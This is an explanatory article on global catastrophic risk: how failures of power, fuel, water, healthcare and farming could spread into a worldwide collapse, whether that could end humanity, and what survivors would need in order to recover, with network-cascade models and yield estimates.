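# Societal collapse and human extinction: how the loss of food, healthcare and logistics could end humanity, and what recovery would take

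## What it would take for collapse to end humanity

Societal collapse is the breakdown of the large systems that keep people alive, such as farming, water supply, power, medicine and government. Individual states and regions have collapsed many times, but the modern world has never collapsed as a whole. Researchers of global catastrophic risk study whether a worldwide collapse could cause human extinction, and whether any survivors could rebuild an industrial society.

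If a war or a pandemic killed a large part of the world's population, and power stations, ports and waterworks stopped within weeks, many more people would die, most of them probably in cities that cannot feed themselves. Extinction would require every remaining group to die out as well, since one lasting group anywhere on Earth would be enough to prevent it. People living off warehouses and supermarket shelves would have to run out before they learned to grow, catch or gather food. Subsistence farmers, who already feed themselves, would have to lose their harvests, and herders, fishing villages and the inhabitants of remote islands would have to fail too. Any group that survived the first years would have to die out later, from too few births or a run of bad luck, with no neighbours left to take over its land.

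### Catastrophe, collapse, extinction and recovery

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within months or years. A pandemic that killed one person in eight over two years, while farms and power plants kept running on reduced staff, would be a global catastrophe but nothing worse. The 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 1% to 5% of the world's people, does not meet the definition.

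If the same pandemic killed or frightened away so many workers that electricity, fuel and clean water failed on every continent and were still off a year later, the result would be *global collapse*. In a global collapse, nearly all the world's critical systems produce little or nothing for more than six months. This definition follows Luisa Rodriguez's study of whether civilisational collapse would lead to extinction. Her critical systems are industrial farming, water supply, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. Healthcare also belongs on the list, since a population without it loses people whom food and water alone would not save. If the systems fail in one country while its neighbours can still send grain and engineers, the collapse is only regional. The six-month threshold is a convention, and a shorter worldwide blackout could also kill huge numbers of people.

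Mass deaths can cause collapse or result from it. A pandemic could kill so many people that too few are left to run essential systems. A long, worldwide loss of electricity would break those systems first, and people would then die of thirst, hunger and untreated illness.

A global collapse could end in extinction, unrecoverable collapse or recovery. *Extinction* means that no one is left alive, for example because the last band of survivors loses its harvest on a cold island. In an *unrecoverable collapse*, people go on farming with hand tools for as long as the species lasts and never regain industrial civilisation. *Recovery* means that industrial technology and large-scale organisation return, even if today's institutions do not. A world that makes steel and runs power grids a thousand years from now would count as recovered, even if nobody alive today would recognise its governments.

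### The chain as a product of probabilities

A disaster could lead to human extinction, or to a failure to rebuild, in five stages. First, the triggering disaster occurs. Second, failures spread in a *cascade*, in which the failure of one system causes failures in the systems that depend on it, until nearly all of them are down. Third, most people die from lack of food, water and medicine. Fourth, the scattered groups that remain either survive or die out. Fifth, if some survive, their descendants either rebuild or do not.

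Write T for a trigger within some stated period, C for the global collapse that follows it, D for mass death that leaves only scattered groups, X for the dying out of every one of those groups, and N for a failure ever to regain industry. The bar in P(C | T) reads "given that": it is the probability of collapse given that the trigger has occurred. Then

P(early extinction) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(D | T, C) × P(X | T, C, D)

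P(permanent stagnation) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(D | T, C) × P(not X | T, C, D) × P(N | T, C, D, not X)

The two branches share their first three factors and part at the fourth. Recovery takes up what remains of the second branch.

Multiplying in this way works even if the links depend on one another, as long as each factor takes account of everything before it. Estimates can easily go wrong on this point. A nuclear war that darkens the sky, for example, makes collapse more likely, worsens the famine that follows, and makes it harder for the last survivors to farm. The product therefore has to be worked out separately for each kind of trigger, since a fourth factor estimated for a pandemic under a clear sky would not apply to such a war.

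Evidence for one link in the chain from collapse to extinction does not establish the next. Proof that a failed grid would stop the water pumps of every large city would not show whether fishing communities in the Pacific would starve. Evidence that a region took centuries to regain its former population shows that recovery can be slow, but a claim that humanity would never recover needs a further argument about what would keep blocking recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about catastrophes that AI might cause, where support for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

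The fourth link differs from the others because it requires many separate failures. Survivors would probably live in small groups far apart, in places damaged to different degrees, so a drought that killed one group would leave most of the others unharmed. Rodriguez bases much of her case against early extinction on this, but the argument is weaker the more the groups' fates depend on the same threats. As an invented example, if ten groups each have a 50% chance of dying out, the chance that all ten do is about one in a thousand if their fates are independent, but one in two if a single threat determines whether they all survive or all die. Such a threat is a *common cause*, and Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculations understate the risk to the extent that common causes operate.

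Rodriguez considers whether three hypothetical disasters of increasing severity would lead to extinction within about a generation. The analysis excludes a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation that end in extinction. Some time limit is necessary, because stagnation cannot last forever either. The warming Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years, and until then a population without industry would have to survive every large eruption and impact with no means of preventing them. Some authors therefore count permanent stagnation as a slow route to extinction.

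### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence between a hazard and human extinction. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from starting, as when astronomers find an asteroid early enough to deflect it. *Response* keeps one that has started from becoming global, as when health authorities contain an outbreak. *Resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. People live all over the planet, some of them out of contact for months at a time or with several years of stored food, and a few survivors might rebuild.

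Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express the probability that a given risk causes extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any one factor halves p. They conclude that a planner should compare how many times the same money could halve each factor, and pay less attention to absolute changes. With a large asteroid, g is close to 1, since the impact harms the whole planet before anyone can respond on a smaller scale. Money does more good when spent on detection and deflection, which lower c, or on securing food, which lowers e. For most other risks, the cheap ways to reduce any one factor soon run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three.

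This reasoning treats the layers as separate, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between them. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow both the spread of the disease and the research that would make it survivable. Collapse looks like the hardest case for this simplification, because one event weakens two layers together. The power cut that spreads the damage also shuts down the laboratories, telephones and ministries that would have organised the response, and it leaves survivors with less to live on.

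Their account of how resilience fails is more useful here than the formula. Direct risks would kill everyone even without a collapse. A poison might fill the atmosphere, a disease with a long incubation period might reach every settlement before anyone fell ill, or some agent might hunt down the survivors. Indirect risks leave people alive but remove what they need to survive. A *habitat risk* ruins the environment, for example when dust from an impact stops crops from growing for many years. A *capability risk* destroys something in society itself, and collapse without recovery is the main example.

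The paper illustrates the branches of early extinction and stagnation with two nuclear wars. In the first, a faulty warning system leads a nuclear power to launch, the smoke causes a nuclear winter, and humanity dies out because it can no longer grow food. In the second, a conventional war escalates into a nuclear one. Enough people survive the aftermath for humanity to continue, but they never recover from the destruction, and long afterwards humanity dies out in another disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided.

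Both wars nevertheless count towards the same e, which is a drawback for studying collapse because e combines two questions that rely on different evidence. The first is whether survivors can eat, avoid disease and find partners, and the evidence comes from agronomy, medicine and population biology. The second is whether their distant descendants can smelt iron and organise a state, and the evidence is mostly historical. A person could reasonably be optimistic about one and pessimistic about the other, and a single number would hide that difference.

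The distinction between direct and indirect risks is also less clear for the most lethal disasters. A disaster that kills 99.9999% of people is technically an indirect risk, because several thousand survive. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out in a note that anything so lethal must have been able to reach almost everyone. It may then be close to reaching the rest, so the survival of a few thousand people is less reassuring than it seems.

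### The paths that survivors could take

A disaster that leaves survivors could lead to several different futures. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts the paths, or trajectories, that civilisation could take over the whole period in which it could exist into four classes. In *status quo* trajectories, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In *catastrophe* trajectories, one or more events do it great harm. In *technological transformation* trajectories, technology puts it on a fundamentally different course, and in *astronomical* trajectories, it expands beyond the Earth. Baum and colleagues doubt that the status quo can last into the distant future, and they expect civilisation eventually either to die out or to change into something else.

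The catastrophe class includes three branches. In the first, humanity goes extinct. In the second, people lose both agriculture and industry and survive by hunting and gathering. In the third, they keep agriculture but lose industry. Either group of survivors may recover, stay as they are, or die out in a later catastrophe. Those who regain industry may go on to technological transformation or expand into space, as today's civilisation might.

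Industry needs a food surplus to support its workers, so a catastrophe that destroys agriculture would probably destroy industry too, while one that destroys industry may leave farming in place. Survivors who had lost both would have to regain farming first. The last factor in the stagnation branch, P(N | T, C, D, not X), therefore covers two steps for these survivors but only one for those who still had farming, depending on the severity of the original disaster. Baum and colleagues drew their curves as illustrations and do not claim they are precise.

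Tonn and MacGregor (2009) imagined a series of catastrophes striking humanity one after another and found it surprisingly hard to reach extinction without a single decisive event. Baum and colleagues find this reasoning compelling but note that disasters without precedent are difficult to judge. Their caution is fair, since an exercise of this kind can only test the catastrophes that someone thought to include.

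### Why the last one per cent matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater because the second, though it kills only slightly more people, also rules out all later generations and whatever they would have done.

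Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* explains that the comparison assumes the remaining 1% can eventually rebuild civilisation. If they cannot, the difference in how bad the two wars are shrinks, by an amount that depends on how long people would last without industry and how good their lives would be. Someone who shares Parfit's view therefore has nearly as much reason to care about the last link of the chain as about the fourth.

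Survey results support Parfit's claim about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his question to British participants, with 80% dead instead of 99%. Of the 213 who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, only 23% judged the difference between 80% and 100% dead to be greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead. In another group, which read that survivors would go on to a very long and far happier future, the share was 77%. The researchers infer that people who get no such prompt think mainly of the immediate deaths and suffering. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two thirds of their American and Chinese respondents called extinction a bad outcome. The Americans ranked preventing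 it below healthcare, poverty and education as a public priority.

Some philosophers defend focusing on the people who actually die in a collapse. Roberts (2025) argues in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists at some time in that outcome. This includes the loss to a person who starves in a collapse, but not to one who is never born because humanity has ended. On this view, other things being equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival, and what matters is to do well by everyone who does or will exist. Someone who holds this view will care most about the third link, where most of the deaths occur, and will want to keep people fed and treated whether or not the species is in danger.

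## How failure spreads through power, fuel, transport and water

A waterworks needs electricity to run its pumps. The power station that supplies it may burn gas from a pipeline that engineers control by telephone and computer. Telephone exchanges also need electricity, as do the pumps that put diesel in the lorries carrying chlorine to the waterworks. Because of loops like these, many researchers expect most deaths in a global catastrophe to come from broken systems rather than from the blast, ash or infection that broke them. Their argument bears on P(C | T), the probability that a trigger leads to global collapse once it occurs.

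### The systemic-risk argument

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks a global catastrophe into a critical system that a threat damages, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. When nobody deflects a large asteroid, for example, the impact spreads dust through the atmosphere, which blocks sunlight and causes the food supply to fail. Without a way to spread, even a serious failure, such as a bad harvest in one country, stays regional. Travel and computer networks have added new ways for damage to spread. A virus can cross the world through airports, and a cyberattack could shut down mines and power plants far from where it began.

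Sorting disasters like this shows where one precaution would help against several. Asteroid impacts, huge eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight, so a food supply that does not depend on the sun would be useful after any of them. But the classification includes no probabilities and no way to tell how often a regional failure would become global.

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) criticise early research for equating risk with the hazard alone. A solar storm that ruins one grid might do little harm to another with spare equipment and well-trained staff, so an estimate of the risk has to include society's vulnerability as well as solar activity.

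Is that vulnerability growing? Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), proposes that if technology goes on developing indefinitely, fragility will rise until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He starts from simple arithmetic. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the whole fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

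If a system needs every part to work and each part has an independent 1% chance of failing, the system has about a 10% chance of failing with ten parts and a 63% chance with a hundred. An old family farm relied on the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and software on distant servers, and a fault in any of these can affect thousands of farms at once.

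Companies often don't know that their suppliers depend on the same source until that source fails. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, healthcare and manufacturing firms, in which 12% to 13% of a firm's direct suppliers relied on the same supplier one step further back. Firms have too little reason to fix this, because a company that fails can lose no more than its own value, while its customers and their customers bear the rest of the damage. Moderate spending on safety can even make matters worse. Failures become rarer, and in the long periods between them companies build more complicated systems, scrap the old machines and lose the workers who knew how to use them.

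Manheim lists the assumptions on which the hypothesis depends. Efficiency must continue to take priority over robustness in at least one critical system, growth must not make spare capacity so cheap that everyone has it, and weaknesses must stay hard to find. All of these could change, and engineers can design a very large network to survive the loss of its parts, as they did with the internet. Carmakers also kept selling cars in other colours during the pigment shortage, which makes that example less alarming. Manheim makes a good case that hidden common suppliers exist, but a much weaker case that collapse is inevitable.

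### Crises that arrive together

*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes how several systems under slowly growing stress can enter crisis at about the same time and make one another worse. It attributes this to the size of the world economy relative to natural resources, the speed and density of its connections, and the growing similarity of its technologies and institutions.

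Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June. Many Americans who had taken out risky mortgages on houses far from work could no longer afford the petrol, and more of them defaulted. Securities backed by those mortgages lost value, the bank Lehman Brothers failed, and banks that could not judge one another's finances stopped doing business with one another. World trade collapsed, and by the end of the year oil cost less than $50 a barrel. Homer-Dixon and colleagues admit that researchers disagree about what set off the crisis, so the role of petrol prices is one interpretation among several.

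Trouble can clearly spread from one system to another, but the world's farms, waterworks and power stations kept running throughout, and central banks halted the crisis within months by pumping in trillions of dollars. Homer-Dixon and colleagues worry more about a crisis in which nobody is left to help. A ruined society could once draw on resources from regions untouched by the crisis, but in a tightly connected world there may be no such regions. Critics reply that crises also push people to invent and adapt. The paper accepts this and describes the century as a race between problems and solutions with an uncertain result.

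The physicist David Korowicz predicted a much faster breakdown in *Trade Off* (2012), where he imagined a break-up of the euro together with a banking crisis. Companies that cannot get credit or trust a payment stop shipping goods, factories that rely on just-in-time deliveries run out of parts and close, and their closure causes more defaults. He expected a food crisis within days in the countries directly hit, production failures starting to spread worldwide within the first week, and damage that might become irreversible in as little as three weeks.

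The euro did not break up, so the scenario as a whole remains untested. Korowicz also thought affordable oil production would begin to decline within a few years, yet the world produced more oil in 2025 than in 2012. Later research with real data supports the link between suppliers and banks. *Estimating the impact of supply chain network contagion on financial stability* used records of nearly all supply relations between Hungarian firms, along with their bank loans. It found that a small number of firms could each set off losses of up to 22% of the banking system's equity if banks recovered nothing from the loans that went bad. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, found that lending between banks amplified the risk from individual firms by a further 12% to 28%. Losses of this size could cause a severe recession, but that would be far less severe than an irreversible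 collapse in three weeks.

Korowicz's other evidence includes the British fuel blockades of September 2000, when protesters cut off refineries and depots and filling stations ran dry within days. *Fuel Panics* (Upton and Nuttall, 2013) describes another serious panic in March 2012, after politicians warned that a strike by tanker drivers might disrupt supplies. The strike never took place, but so many motorists filled up at once that a working supply chain could not keep up. Nobody could have predicted this from a diagram of pipes and depots. Both shortages ended within weeks.

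### The mathematics of coupled networks

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents the best-known physics model of how much damage two interdependent systems can take before both fail. One network might represent power stations and the other the computers that control them. Each power station is paired with one computer, and each depends on the other. Within each network, nodes are linked at random, with an average of k links per node. A node works only if it belongs to the one large connected cluster in its own network and its partner works too.

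Now some disaster destroys part of one network, so that only a share p of the nodes remains. Their partners fail with them. Some of the remaining nodes lose their connection to the main cluster and stop working, their partners in the other network stop as well, this cuts off more nodes there, and the damage passes back and forth until it stops or nothing is left. The share P of nodes still working at the end satisfies

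P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

A node escapes the original damage with probability p. To survive, it must also have at least one link to a working node. It has kP such links on average, and if links are random, the chance of having none is exp(−kP). The bracket is therefore the chance of being connected in one network, and it is squared because the node and its partner must both have a connection. For a single network, the bracket is not squared.

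The square makes the system collapse suddenly. Writing y for kP turns the equation into kp = y/(1 − exp(−y))². The right-hand side is never less than 2.4554, which it reaches at y = 1.2564. If p is below 2.4554/k, the only solution is P = 0, and both networks fragment completely. Just above that threshold, a share of 1.2564/k still works, so a slight fall in p can take the system from a substantial size to nothing. A single network shrinks smoothly to nothing as p falls to 1/k.

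With k = 4, a single network fragments only after losing 75% of its nodes, while a coupled pair fragments after losing about 39%. If the disaster destroys 38%, the cascade stops with 37% of the original nodes still working. If it destroys 40%, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39%, 36% and 34%, changes little for a while, and finally drops to zero. A single network would have kept 53% working after the same loss.

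Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, extended the formula to n coupled networks by replacing the square with the power n. For k = 4 it gives these results:

| Coupled networks | Initial loss that fragments them all | Share still working just before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | close to 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 23% | 48% |
| 4 | 12% | 58% |
| 5 | 4% | 67% |

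With six networks, k = 4 is too few links for any of them to hold together. Real countries have lost more than one node in twenty and recovered, but the model, taken literally, implies that power, fuel, transport, water and communications would all fail completely after a loss of that size. The model must therefore leave out something important.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes no repair, substitution or rationing. In a real blackout, crews start work within minutes, and the failure spreads only if it moves faster than their repairs. A town can bring in water by tanker, and a control room can switch to radio. A grid operator can cut off some districts to save the rest, whereas a node in the model either works fully or not at all. A town that keeps its lights on with its own small hydroelectric plant would count as dead in the model, because it has lost its link to the main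 cluster.

Backup supplies can also make failure less abrupt. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviewed what happens when some nodes do not depend on the other network, for instance because a server has an emergency power supply. If few enough nodes are dependent, the network declines gradually, as a single network would, instead of collapsing suddenly. Oil reserves can protect countries in a similar way. From the end of February 2026, the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20% of the world's oil supply, was almost fully closed to oil shipments. FREE Policy Briefs, a series from a network of economics institutes, rated India the most vulnerable of the larger economies, partly because it has little oil storage.

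The most serious challenge to the model is that connections can also stop a cascade. When a power line fails, its current shifts onto others, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Operators need working communications to see the overload and reduce supply or demand in time. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, attached a communication network to it, and disabled 5% of the nodes at random. When the communication nodes had batteries, more coupling made the grid safer, and this held even when local power cuts could disable some of them. Coupling did harm only in an extreme version in which any failed communication node immediately shut down its generator or consumers, a design that engineers try to avoid.

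This result undermines the claim that more connection always increases danger, though it covers only two kinds of network and the first stage of a failure. The batteries that protect communications last for hours or days, so in a blackout of several weeks a real grid would increasingly resemble the extreme version. More realistic models do not always predict less fragility. Korkali and colleagues found the Polish grid considerably more fragile when they simulated overloads than when they used a simple model of contagion.

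### A long blackout from the first hour to the first year

Several kinds of event could cut power over a large area. In a geomagnetic storm, material thrown out by the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines. One such storm shut down Quebec's grid for about nine hours in March 1989. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth would produce an electromagnetic pulse over an area the size of a continent. Hackers can open circuit breakers through control software, as they did in Ukraine in December 2015, though crews restored power within hours by operating the switches by hand. A pandemic could also leave too few people to run the grid. Most of these events would spare some continents, whose factories could supply the rest with equipment. A long, worldwide loss of infrastructure would take an exceptional storm or pandemic, or many attacks at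 once.

In the first minutes of a blackout, trains stop, lifts trap their passengers, and traffic lights go dark. Card payments and cash machines fail. People on the upper floors of tall buildings lose water almost at once because electric pumps deliver it. Other households can draw on water towers and hilltop reservoirs, which typically hold about a day's supply. Hospitals, data centres and telephone exchanges switch to batteries and diesel generators.

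In a blackout, mobile phone masts begin to fail after a few hours. Food keeps for about four hours in a closed refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer. Sewage backs up where it has to be pumped uphill. Filling stations may have thousands of litres of fuel in underground tanks, but without electricity they cannot pump it out or take payment. By the second or third day, shops have sold most of their stock and delivery lorries are running out of diesel. The taps are dry in many cities, and people drink from rivers contaminated with untreated sewage. In 2011 the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment studied a hypothetical blackout of two weeks or more across several German states. It concluded that after a few days the authorities could no longer reliably supply people with what they needed to live.

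Restarting the grid gets harder the longer a blackout lasts. Most power stations need outside electricity to start up, so engineers begin with a few that do not, often hydroelectric plants, and reconnect the rest piece by piece. They rely on telephones and on the batteries that run substation switches. Those batteries go flat within a day or so unless someone brings a generator. After a week, backup generators depend on new deliveries of diesel, and waterworks still running use up their treatment chemicals over the following weeks. Refineries and pipelines need electricity to produce and move the diesel, so the shortages of power and fuel would now prolong each other, as in the network models. A government would have to choose which waterworks and refineries got the last of the fuel.

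Broken transformers would make the problem last for years. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build many of them to order, and in the mid-2020s buyers often waited two to four years for delivery. Utilities keep some spares and can move units from less important sites. Foreign factories could eventually replace a few dozen transformers if a storm destroyed them in one country, but those factories would have no power if the storm destroyed thousands on every continent.

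### Unattended reactors and spent fuel

Nuclear power stations need electricity even after they shut down, because their fuel keeps producing heat and must be cooled. A large reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 megawatts a day later. Batteries can run essential instruments and valves for some hours, and many stations store enough diesel for backup generators to power cooling for about a week. When Spain's grid failed in April 2025, its reactors shut down automatically and the generators took over successfully. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the generators, and three reactor cores melted within days.

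Used nuclear fuel sits under water in pools, sometimes for decades. If the pumps stop, the water warms and boils away, and after days or weeks the fuel may be exposed and catch fire. A full pool can contain more long-lived radioactive caesium than a reactor core. Older fuel in dry casks is much safer because air cools it without pumps. Staff who knew that the diesel for the backup generators would run out could shut their reactors down early, leaving much less heat to remove, and could top up the pools with fire hoses. In a collapse that unfolds over months, they would probably have time to do this if they stayed at work.

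Chernobyl killed about 30 people within a few months and left roughly 10,000 square kilometres contaminated enough for the Soviet authorities to impose strict controls. If all of the world's 440 or so power reactors melted down and each contaminated as much land, with no overlap, the total would be about 3% of the Earth's land surface. Fires in the spent-fuel pools could raise this several times over, but five times as much would still leave 85% of the land below that level of contamination. Only about seven of the reactors are south of the equator. Many people would develop cancer, and some good farmland near cities would be dangerous to use. These rough figures support Rodriguez, who expects meltdowns to add to the death toll but not to kill everyone or lower fertility and life expectancy enough to threaten the species.

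### How fast real grids came back

On 28 April 2025, shortly after half past twelve, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds. Voltage rose beyond safe limits, generators disconnected to prevent damage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Trains stopped with tens of thousands of passengers on board, card payments failed, and mobile coverage declined during the afternoon. Engineers restored supply by restarting hydroelectric plants and importing power from France and Morocco. The Portuguese transmission grid was running again soon after midnight, and the Spanish one by about four in the morning.

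Cuba has repeatedly restarted its grid with far fewer resources. Torres (2026), in *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout*, reported in July that the state utility had reconnected the whole country two days after its fourth nationwide blackout of the year. Even when connected, the grid has been short of electricity. According to Walter (2026), in *7 Unexpected Realities of Long-Term Blackouts*, the utility's own figures for 2025 show an average daily shortfall of about 1,600 megawatts, with half of demand unmet on the worst days. These restarts, in a poor country with worn-out power stations, count against the idea that a national blackout soon becomes permanent. But the grid has also stayed in a bad state for about two years without recovering or collapsing, an outcome the network model does not include.

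Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, or about 0.09% of the population. Ships brought in fuel, food and generators, and many residents left for the mainland. About half of customers had electricity again within roughly three months.

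All of these places had outside help or at least outside trade. Their experience shows that a cascade can stop and reverse when fuel and spare parts are available from elsewhere, but not what would happen if every country needed the same transformers at once.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Articles and speeches about the power grid often say that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year if it failed. The number goes back to a July 2008 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee. Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, had read the manuscript of William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which an electromagnetic pulse disables the United States and 90% of the population dies within a year. He asked William Graham, who chaired a commission Congress had set up to study such attacks, whether this was realistic. Graham said the commission thought it was in the correct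 range. He reasoned that the country had once lived without modern infrastructure, and that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could probably survive as a rural economy.

In its own report that year, the commission warned that many people might die for lack of basic necessities, but it gave no number. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, presented 90% as the commission's estimate in later testimony. So a figure that came from a novel, and that an expert had endorsed briefly and informally, gradually came to look like the result of a study.

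Graham's reasoning does not hold up well. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but it could have fed more, since it was exporting food. By 1900 it had 76 million people and almost no electricity on its farms. But 76 million is not a safe estimate of how many people the country could support without electricity today either, because in 1900 it also had railways, coal, millions of working horses and people who knew how to use them.

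Stored food could keep the death toll lower, at least in the first year. American farms and silos usually hold about 300 million tonnes of maize in early December, enough calories to feed 340 million people for around four years. Just before the harvest, the stock falls to roughly 40 million tonnes, enough for about six months. Most of the maize is in the Midwest, far from the largest cities, and people would need to move and grind it with very little diesel. They would also need clean water long before they needed the maize. The death toll would therefore depend mostly on whether a government could keep a few railways, pumps and refineries running.

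The figure also depends on the whole country staying dark for a year. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, found that a high-altitude explosion could black out several states but would probably destroy few large transformers. Former members of the commission rejected this as too optimistic, and outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because much of the test data is secret. If the country did stay dark for a year and nobody sent help, tens of millions of people would probably die, and a majority of the population might. Nobody has published a calculation that arrives at 90%, and even that toll would leave 34 million people alive in the United States.

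### Would losing half the workforce stop everything?

A pandemic would leave the transformers intact but take away the people who maintain them. COVID-19 is the only recent test on a world scale. The International Labour Organization estimates that people worked over a sixth fewer hours in the second quarter of 2020 than before the pandemic. Outbreaks closed American slaughterhouses and briefly cut the country's beef and pork processing by more than a third, but most plants were back near normal by mid-June. World trade in goods dropped sharply and had recovered by early 2021, though a shortage of computer chips held back car factories for much longer. Power and water systems kept working almost everywhere throughout the pandemic.

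The COVID-19 pandemic is weak evidence of what a far deadlier disease would do to these systems. Governments chose which businesses to close, and power station workers kept going to work because their risk of dying was small. If a disease killed half of those who caught it, many of these workers might stay at home. An essay from the IMF (2020) took the pandemic as a sign that the world's systems were becoming more fragile and that worse shocks would follow, but one could as easily read the pandemic as evidence of resilience.

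Rodriguez considers a pandemic that kills half of humanity and damages no infrastructure. One expert told her that some resilience specialists expect the economy to collapse once 40% of people have died or stopped working. She could not find a written source for this threshold, so it deserves little weight until someone produces one. Lewis Dartnell, who helped to supervise her study and wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thinks civilisation would probably collapse at a loss of 50% or even less. Several researchers at Princeton University who study global systemic risk agree, arguing that modern industries have given up spare capacity for efficiency and depend on goods from all over the world. Even a factory with enough workers would stop if a supplier abroad had closed.

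Rodriguez is more optimistic. Four billion people would still be alive, with their knowledge and all their equipment, and she expects that they could keep critical systems running in at least some places. Most of the experts she interviewed thought that some regions might lose their systems for a time but that a global failure of all systems was exceedingly unlikely.

An invented example shows where they disagree. Suppose a country has 50 essential plants, each with ten specialists and each needing at least three to run. A disease kills half of all specialists at random. Any one plant has about a 95% chance of keeping at least three, but the chance that all 50 do is only about 6%. If every plant depends on all the others, as the pessimists fear, the whole system will almost certainly stop. But about 250 specialists are still alive and the plants need only 150, so a government that could move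 specialists between plants could run all of them. The survivors would also need only about half as much water and power as before.

The outcome would depend on how quickly people died, whether the remaining specialists could travel and were willing to work, and how long it took to train new ones. Many replacements could be trained if the deaths were spread over two years, but almost none if they happened within two weeks. Dartnell could well be right about many countries, especially those that import their fuel and spare parts. But Rodriguez has the better argument about whether the collapse would be global, since a few regions with their own food, fuel and engineers would be enough to prevent that.

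## Feeding people without industry, trade or sunlight

A global collapse could leave eight billion people to feed without power, fuel or transport. The probability that it leads to mass death, P(D | T, C), depends largely on what farmers could still grow and whether the food could reach anyone beyond the nearest towns. Farmers who lost only electricity and diesel would still have warm soil and daylight, but after a nuclear war or a huge eruption they might have little of either for years. The most extreme case that anyone has studied in detail is the loss of every crop on Earth at once.

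### Farming without fertiliser, fuel or pumps

Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, and refineries supply the diesel for tractors and many irrigation pumps. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans would drop after an *infrastructure loss*, a long, worldwide loss of electricity and the industry that runs on it. These four crops provide 57% of the calories people eat.

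The researchers divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across. They compared cells where farmers use plenty of fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery with cells where farmers use little, allowing for climate and soil. Their model has the form

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is an input, such as kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, or a local condition, such as the length of the growing season. Each β is the strength of that x's effect. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, the effects of losing several inputs multiply. If a field lost 40% of its yield without irrigation and 30% of the rest without machinery, it would keep 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of its original yield.

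Farmers would still have diesel in the first year, because the world's tanks hold about 147 million tonnes of it and agriculture burns about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Fertiliser and pesticide would fall to about a tenth of normal, because factories make only slightly more than farmers use each year. Electric irrigation pumps would stop at once. From the second year on, farmers would have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticide. Cattle would pull the ploughs, and their manure would be the only nitrogen farmers added to the soil. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed one animal for every five hectares and about 40 kilograms of nitrogen per animal per year, which comes to 8 kilograms per hectare. The average hectare of cropland now gets about 75 kilograms from fertiliser alone.

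| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year | Most important input, and the loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% | Nitrogen, 45% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% | Irrigation, 40% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% | Machinery, 36% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% | Unclear |

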